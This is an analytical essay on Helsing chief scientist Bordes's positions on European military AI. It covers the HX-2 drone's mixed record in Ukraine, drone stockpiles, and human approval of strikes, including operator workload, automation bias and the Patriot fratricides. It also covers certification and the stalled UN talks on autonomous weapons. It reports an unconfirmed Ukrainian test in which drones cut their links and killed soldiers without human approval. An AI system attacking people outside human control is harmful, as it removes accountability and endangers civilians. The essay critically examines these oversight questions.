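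The same ambition lies behind Clarity, a platform Helsing launched in November 2026 to process large amounts of military data. Linnemann's *Clarity* (2026) describes the platform as under European control, and Deccan Chronicle's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026) presents it as a rival to the software of Palantir, an American company.

"European control" does not specify which European government is in control. Bordes told the students that Helsing develops its technology with France, Germany and Britain, and Britain is no longer in the European Union. These governments can block arms exports from their territory, but that does not give France the right to inspect or change code that Helsing wrote for Germany.

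The most convincing example of sovereignty so far comes from Germany. In November 2026 Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code for the first version of MissionOSBw, the core software of Germany's uncrewed combat-aircraft project. The German state owns the code, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). It can therefore have its own engineers inspect the software or pay another company to continue the work. This is a much stronger form of sovereignty than a list of shareholders provides, but it belongs to Germany rather than Europe and covers only one program.

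Bordes said that Helsing trusts its three partner democracies and their allies but reserves the right to decide internally which countries it works with. This may keep its weapons from a government that would misuse them, even where an export licence would allow the sale. It also lets a private board, which voters cannot remove, make a decision about foreign policy. A small European country that Helsing turned down would depend on someone else's judgement, which is what Bordes wants Europe to avoid.

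### Weapons before orders

Helsing develops its weapons with investors' money before any government has ordered them. The founders have defended this model in more detail than Bordes has. They told Resilience Media that an established arms company waits for the state to define what it needs and spends about 3% of its budget on research and development, while a company like theirs spends 30% to 40%. If the product fails, the loss falls on investors rather than taxpayers. Reil added that Europe could not wait five to seven years and then hope to catch up. In Dubai, Bordes asked governments for clear rules that stay the same for five to ten years, to give builders confidence.

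Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde agree with part of this. They want Europe to pay for prototypes and production capacity before there is an order, because this shortens the time between an idea and a usable weapon. They also confirm that the established companies tend to invest only when a public contract covers the risk.

But the Ifri paper proposes a different remedy from Helsing's. Köhler argues that Europe fails in AI because governments spread money across many countries and companies instead of picking champions. The small companies compete for a few years, he said, until an American firm with 10 to 1,000 times the resources wipes them out. The Ifri paper warns against reducing the newcomers to a few "champions". It attributes the fragmentation to distrust between start-ups and established manufacturers, and to the lack of a single European market. Large companies fear that start-ups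 will take most of the profit, and start-ups struggle with security clearances, contracts and certification. A well-funded start-up can overcome some of these obstacles, but it cannot create a common market. The paper recommends open technical standards so that an army can combine products from several suppliers without becoming tied to one.

Köhler has a point about scale, since training large models is expensive. But an army that relies on a single national champion has few alternatives when that company's product disappoints, and a company that has already spent billions of its investors' money has a strong incentive to emphasise how many weapons Europe needs. Private investors also don't carry all the risk, because Germany paid for the drones that went to Ukraine, some of which performed badly.

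### The HX-2 in Ukraine

Bordes told the students he was proud that Helsing's drones had helped Ukraine defend itself. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation that listed problems with the drones. About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage, and only 25% of the HX-2s had taken off in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, according to Kyiv Post's account. The drones also lacked all three promised AI functions, which were meant to guide them in mid-flight, spot targets by camera and steer the final approach. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings. The ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the document.

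A separate confidential briefing recorded 5 successes in 14 HX-2 missions, or 36%, according to Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*. The video link was unstable, and the camera had no zoom, so operators had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it. With so few missions, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 13% to 65%.

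Helsing replied that the HX-2 had hit its targets in close to 100% of military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It also said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order it, Chomsky reported in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. Both sets of figures could be accurate. A drone can hit nearly every target on a test range and still fail at the front, where the enemy jams its signals and the crew launches it from a wood.

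The best independent account is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), whose reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk in March. The HX-2's motor failed to start at first, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and the crew gave up when clouds made navigation difficult. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and had video of the strike. The commander praised the drone's speed but said it was vulnerable to jamming. At least some of the AI was working by then. The drone could pick out a target and, once the pilot had confirmed it, fly the rest of the way by itself, but it could not tell whether the target was already destroyed. The unit's senior sergeant wanted to keep using the HX-2. He said the HF-1 had also started badly but now hit more than half its targets in the area.

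Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question about the hit rate. In October, Rozouvan's industry source said Ukraine had flown thousands of missions with the drone since October 2025. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless most of those missions came after the spring.

Later tests have gone better. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said that the HX-2 found and tracked targets with its onboard vision and flew under jamming in an exercise in Lithuania (Großwald, *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*). Helsing reported a "100% strike rate" from three weeks of European trials in Portugal, where the organisers blocked satellite navigation. In November the drone passed German tests with live warheads, but the procurement office did not disclose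 the number of shots or the success rate (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The HX-2 has probably improved a good deal since 2025, but no independent source has published a combat hit rate that would confirm it.

### A warehouse full of drones

Helsing is planning for far more drones than Germany has discussed so far. At its 2025 press day, the company said that the German army might use 2,000 drones a day in a war with Russia and would need 60 days' supply, or 120,000. It said Russia might destroy 40% to 50% of the stockpile in the first hours, so Germany should keep nearer 200,000. That would cover a 40% loss, but a 50% loss would require 240,000. These totals all depend on the estimate of daily use, which comes from a briefing that Helsing, which sells drones, passed on to journalists.

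Stored drones also go out of date. Helsing replaced the HF-1 with the HX-2 within about a year, and it told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to Russia's changing jamming. New software can fix some of this in a stored drone, but it can't add zoom to a camera that lacks it. A government might do better to keep a smaller stock and pay for factories that can quickly expand production of the latest model. This is plausible for Helsing's drones, which are simple enough that workers can put together the basic frame in about 45 minutes.

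Even a stock of drones that stayed up to date might bring only a stalemate. If both armies have drones in such numbers, neither can move troops or tanks without losing them, and the front may barely move, much as in eastern Ukraine. For a country that only wants to hold its border, a stalemate is better than defeat, and that prospect might deter an attack. A stalemate would be much less useful to a Baltic country that had lost territory in the first few days and needed to retake it.

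## What does he say about the ethics and risks of AI in war, and do his arguments hold?

Bordes has said little in public about the ethics of his work, and most of what he has said concerns who decides to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each strike. With a human "on the loop", a person supervises and can intervene, but the weapon does not wait for approval.

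Real weapons don't always fit these terms. The HX-2's final approach, for example, is autonomous, but a human is still in the loop because a pilot has to confirm the target first. De Rochegonde (2022) writes in *Deus ex machina* that disputes over the meaning of "autonomy" have held back the development and regulation of such weapons.

### Who decides to fire

At École Polytechnique in June 2026, Bordes called AI "merely an aid" and said that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". He added that engineers could help by building interfaces that set limits and require several military experts to approve a decision. When a student asked whether an army without humans was possible, Bordes replied that it was hard to imagine fighter jets flown only by AI. This answer is slightly odd because he is chief scientist of a company developing an uncrewed fighter jet. According to École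 Polytechnique, he expected more aircraft and fewer pilots in the air, with the pilots "intervening only when necessary".

That last phrase describes a human on the loop. Bordes did not contradict himself, because he was talking about flying, and an aircraft can fly itself and still need a person's approval to fire. But a person responsible for more machines has less time for each decision. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that his team in Paris was working on a way for one person to oversee several HX-2 drones.

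The operator's time runs out quickly. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to switch to its video and work out what is on the screen.

| Drones per operator | Average time between requests | Time left to judge each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 seconds | 585 seconds |
| 5 | 120 seconds | 105 seconds |
| 10 | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |

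Going from 10 drones to 20 cuts the time for judgement by two thirds, because switching still takes 15 seconds. Real requests would also come in bursts. If they arrived at random, an operator with ten drones would receive about 22% of them within 15 seconds of the previous request, before taking in the picture for that one.

Good design can ease this. A circling drone can wait for an answer while its battery lasts and the target stays where it is. Software can also discard weak candidates, although the operator then never sees what it discarded. Bordes's idea of requiring several approvals would make each check more reliable, but the army saves far less labour if three people have to examine every request from ten drones.

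Operators of Israel's targeting program Lavender had only a few tens of seconds to approve a target, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde's *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026). They were in the loop by any formal definition. Requiring a person to approve each strike is therefore little safeguard unless that person also has enough time and information to refuse.

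Helsing pledges that no machine will make the final decision. When it announced a partnership with Airbus on uncrewed aircraft, its co-founder Gundbert Scherf promised that a human would "always" be in the loop, but he also expected "a high degree of autonomy" in the most dangerous parts of a mission, according to Airbus (2024). Simon Brunjes, who runs Helsing's land business, said at the 2025 press day that if one of its drones loses contact, it abandons the attack and flies back to where it last had a link, where a person decides again. Brunjes had seen targets close to Ukrainian kindergartens and wanted a human to make such decisions.

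He also said that removing the human was technically possible, and that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be different. If the other side had no such scruples, he argued, Europe must not lose because of its own, Resilience Media reported. Helsing could therefore change its pledge, which is least certain to hold in the kind of war it tells Europe to prepare for. Bordes has not endorsed that exception, but he declined to tell MIT Technology Review whether drones already in the field could be switched to full autonomy. He may have had a good military reason, since Russia could exploit knowledge of what an HX-2 does when its link fails, but the public still has only the company's word to rely on.

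Somebody may already have taken the step that Helsing rules out. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that a swarm of ten drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in a test around mid-2024. After switching to a "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets and attacked without human approval. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and its official rules prohibit using AI in the final stage of an interception, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim depends on one man in the drone business, but it is technically plausible. The military motive is also obvious, because a drone that attacks without a communications link can keep operating when that link is jammed.

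### Does more AI lead to more ethical decisions?

According to Prickett, Bordes said in Dubai in 2025, "Paradoxically, putting more AI into defense situations creates more ethical outcomes." He reasoned that people who have more live data than they can interpret must decide late or on partial information, so they make more mistakes. Software that sorts the data, he argued, helps them understand the situation better and leaves the decision to them.

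Part of this is widely accepted. Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) argues that people cannot manage drone swarms and jamming without help from AI, although Airbus has a commercial interest in saying so. Amnesty International has no such interest, and its *Usage d'armes létales autonomes pilotées par l'IA* (2026) says that some autonomous functions, such as better reconnaissance of the terrain, make civilians safer. It accepts AI that analyses data and suggests strategies, but opposes automating the decision to shoot. Bordes says he draws the line there too.

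But people who receive advice from a machine tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than people who had no aid. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The volunteers were not soldiers choosing targets, but there is no obvious reason why soldiers under fire would be more careful.

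De Roucy-Rochegonde sees the same automation bias in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in early 2026. The attackers struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours, or one every 48 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System. On the first day they also bombed a primary school in Minab, killing 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence that no AI program had flagged. Outdated intelligence has caused such disasters without AI, so the strike does not prove that automation bias was to blame. But it weakens the argument that faster processing makes decisions better informed, as does Bordes's own warning about poor data.

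Helsing concedes on its website that a person's effectiveness in scrutinising AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the interface and how reliable the AI seems. The last factor is awkward for a company trying to build reliable AI, because each improvement gives the operator more reason to check its output less closely.

Whether Bordes is right also depends on how many strikes the software makes possible. In a hypothetical case, an overloaded staff without AI orders 100 strikes and picks the wrong target in 10 of them. With software that picks the wrong target only 2% of the time, the same staff can order 1,000 strikes. If they approve every target it proposes, they make 20 mistakes, twice as many, even though each strike is a fifth as likely to have the wrong target. If they catch four out of five of the software's errors, they make only 4.

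His claim could therefore be true of each decision but false of the war as a whole. It holds best where an army uses AI to examine the same number of targets more carefully. If armies use drones at the rate Helsing expects, the quality of the human check matters a great deal. Settling the question would require error rates with and without AI, which Prickett's account of the talk doesn't include.

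### The Patriot precedent

Bordes also told his Dubai audience that soldiers have worked with automatic systems for decades. His example was Patriot, an American air-defence system that can intercept missiles automatically. He said such systems are automatic because people "can't physically analyze the data fast enough", and that this kind of automation is "already robustly tested and documented".

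He is right about the history. Armée de Terre's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), a French army paper, likewise says that the speed of missiles and aircraft gradually led armies to delegate decisions to machines. But Patriot is also the best-known example of what can go wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

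The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. With that many sorties, software that misread one friendly flight in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms for the nine real missiles. Patriot had been well tested against missiles, but much less so among large numbers of friendly aircraft.

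The precedent applies to only some of what Helsing sells. An incoming ballistic missile has a distinctive path, nobody on board and no way to surrender. A man near a trench may be a soldier, a medic, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and a drone's camera may not show which. Speed is also a weaker excuse for a loitering munition, which can circle while a person checks the target, than for Patriot, whose operators may have only seconds. The argument does suit Helsing's new interceptor missiles, because their targets have nobody on board.

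Helsing's Benjamin Tallis made a broader argument of this type at a European conference on internet policy in May 2025. He said commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates, and an autonomous weapon is one more step in that tradition. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, answered that AI changes how a whole organisation makes decisions, and that a commander's intent is hard to translate for a machine (Digital Watch, *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). A lieutenant can ask what an unclear order means, and a court can punish one who commits a crime. The French defence ministry's ethics committee also rejects the idea of simple continuity, describing autonomous weapons in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* as a real technological and ethical break.

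### Certificates, stable rules and a treaty

Bordes said at Sciences Po, the Paris university, in June 2024 that weapons already have safety standards and certification. This is true, as the HX-2's qualification process in Germany shows. But certification mainly establishes that a weapon works as specified. It does not determine whom an army may attack with it or whether a person must approve the attack.

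Software updates make even the narrower task harder. According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. A certificate for an HX-2 drone that asks for approval would be a poor guide to the same drone after an update removed that step. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the law firm CMS, recommends a legal review before an army deploys such a system and another whenever its functions change materially.

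Frequent reviews need not conflict with the five to ten years of stable rules that Bordes asked for in Dubai, where he complained that it is very hard to adapt regulation "to something changing every month". A rule about a particular type of neural network would soon be out of date, but a rule that a person must approve every attack on people could stay the same for decades, whatever technology the weapon contained. It would suit an international treaty, since treaties are even harder to change than laws.

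The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not contain such a rule because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It may apply if a border force uses the same system. The laws of war, export controls and procurement rules still apply to Helsing's weapons. The European Defence Fund also does not fund systems that would select and strike individuals without meaningful human control, but this condition only binds companies that take its grants, and a company with billions from private investors can operate without them.

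Aloisia Wörgetter, an Austrian ambassador, argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the conference where Tallis spoke. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Austria argues that these judgements need meaningful human control, that somebody must be accountable for them, and that without a treaty states will fall into an arms race. Autonomous weapons could also spread well beyond states, because software is easy to copy and many armed groups already use drones, though mostly not autonomous ones. De Roucy-Rochegonde counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks in 2025, while only 10 had access to armed drones in 2010.

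Opponents of a treaty reply that an enemy might sign it and cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may be a single setting, and a drone without a radio link may leave no video or operator's log. No proposal fully solves this serious problem. Yet Brunjes's remark also shows why a treaty would be useful. If each side gives up human approval because it expects the other to do so, both may end up with weapons that neither wanted. Even an imperfect treaty would bind companies in the countries that joined, because those companies depend on their governments for contracts and export licences.

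The United Nations talks made little progress in 2026. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 22 October, 50 states called for formal negotiations, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that France and Germany were among them but Britain, the third of Helsing's partner democracies, was not. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls.

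Early on Saturday 21 November, the draft text at the Geneva conference still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and the conference changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. The countries have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord and have not promised that it will be binding. Bordes can therefore expect the five years without new international rules that he wanted, but he is unlikely to get the clarity he also wanted.

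### Engineers and soldiers

A student at École Polytechnique raised the fear of ending up on the "wrong side of history". Bordes answered that Helsing equips soldiers but "we are not the decision-makers". He said everyone is responsible at their own level, and described his job as making the most reliable and secure system possible. In the school's summary, the engineer is responsible for the technology and the soldier for strategy on the battlefield.

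This division is partly reasonable. An engineer in Paris can't judge whether a particular building near Pokrovsk is a legitimate target. But engineers do decide how long the operator sees the picture, how the screen shows uncertainty, and whether a drone that loses its link turns back or attacks. Bordes's proposal for interfaces that require several approvals assumes that engineers make such decisions. Responsibility for a failure may lie with the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state, and CMS argues that investigators would have to examine the whole chain from design to use. If everyone is responsible only at their own level, nobody may be responsible for an error that arises between two levels.

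Arthur Mensch, the head of Helsing's partner Mistral, puts a similar view more bluntly. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in May 2026, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to make such decisions, and asked who his company was to tell soldiers what they may do. Like Bordes, he said a company should choose its customers. Mistral earns 10% to 15% of its revenue from defence.

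Anthropic, the American AI company, took the opposite position and tried to bar the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. De Roucy-Rochegonde objects that a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. Mensch's point about legitimacy is reasonable here, since nobody elected Anthropic. But a supplier that refuses to build something isn't governing anyone, and the state can look for another supplier.

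Helsing stands somewhere between the two. It leaves the use of its weapons to soldiers but promises that a human will decide on every strike, which is a limit on use. That promise conflicts with the sovereignty Bordes wants for Europe. A government that owns its source code, as Germany does for MissionOSBw, could have its own engineers remove an approval step without asking Helsing. To prevent that, Helsing would have to keep some control over its customers' weapons, and Europe would again depend on a supplier's consent.

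Mensch also told AFP there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of a human-level AI running amok, because Mistral always deploys its systems where it can unplug them. A drone that has lost its radio link is harder to shut down. Bordes does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI escaping human control or about catastrophic risk.
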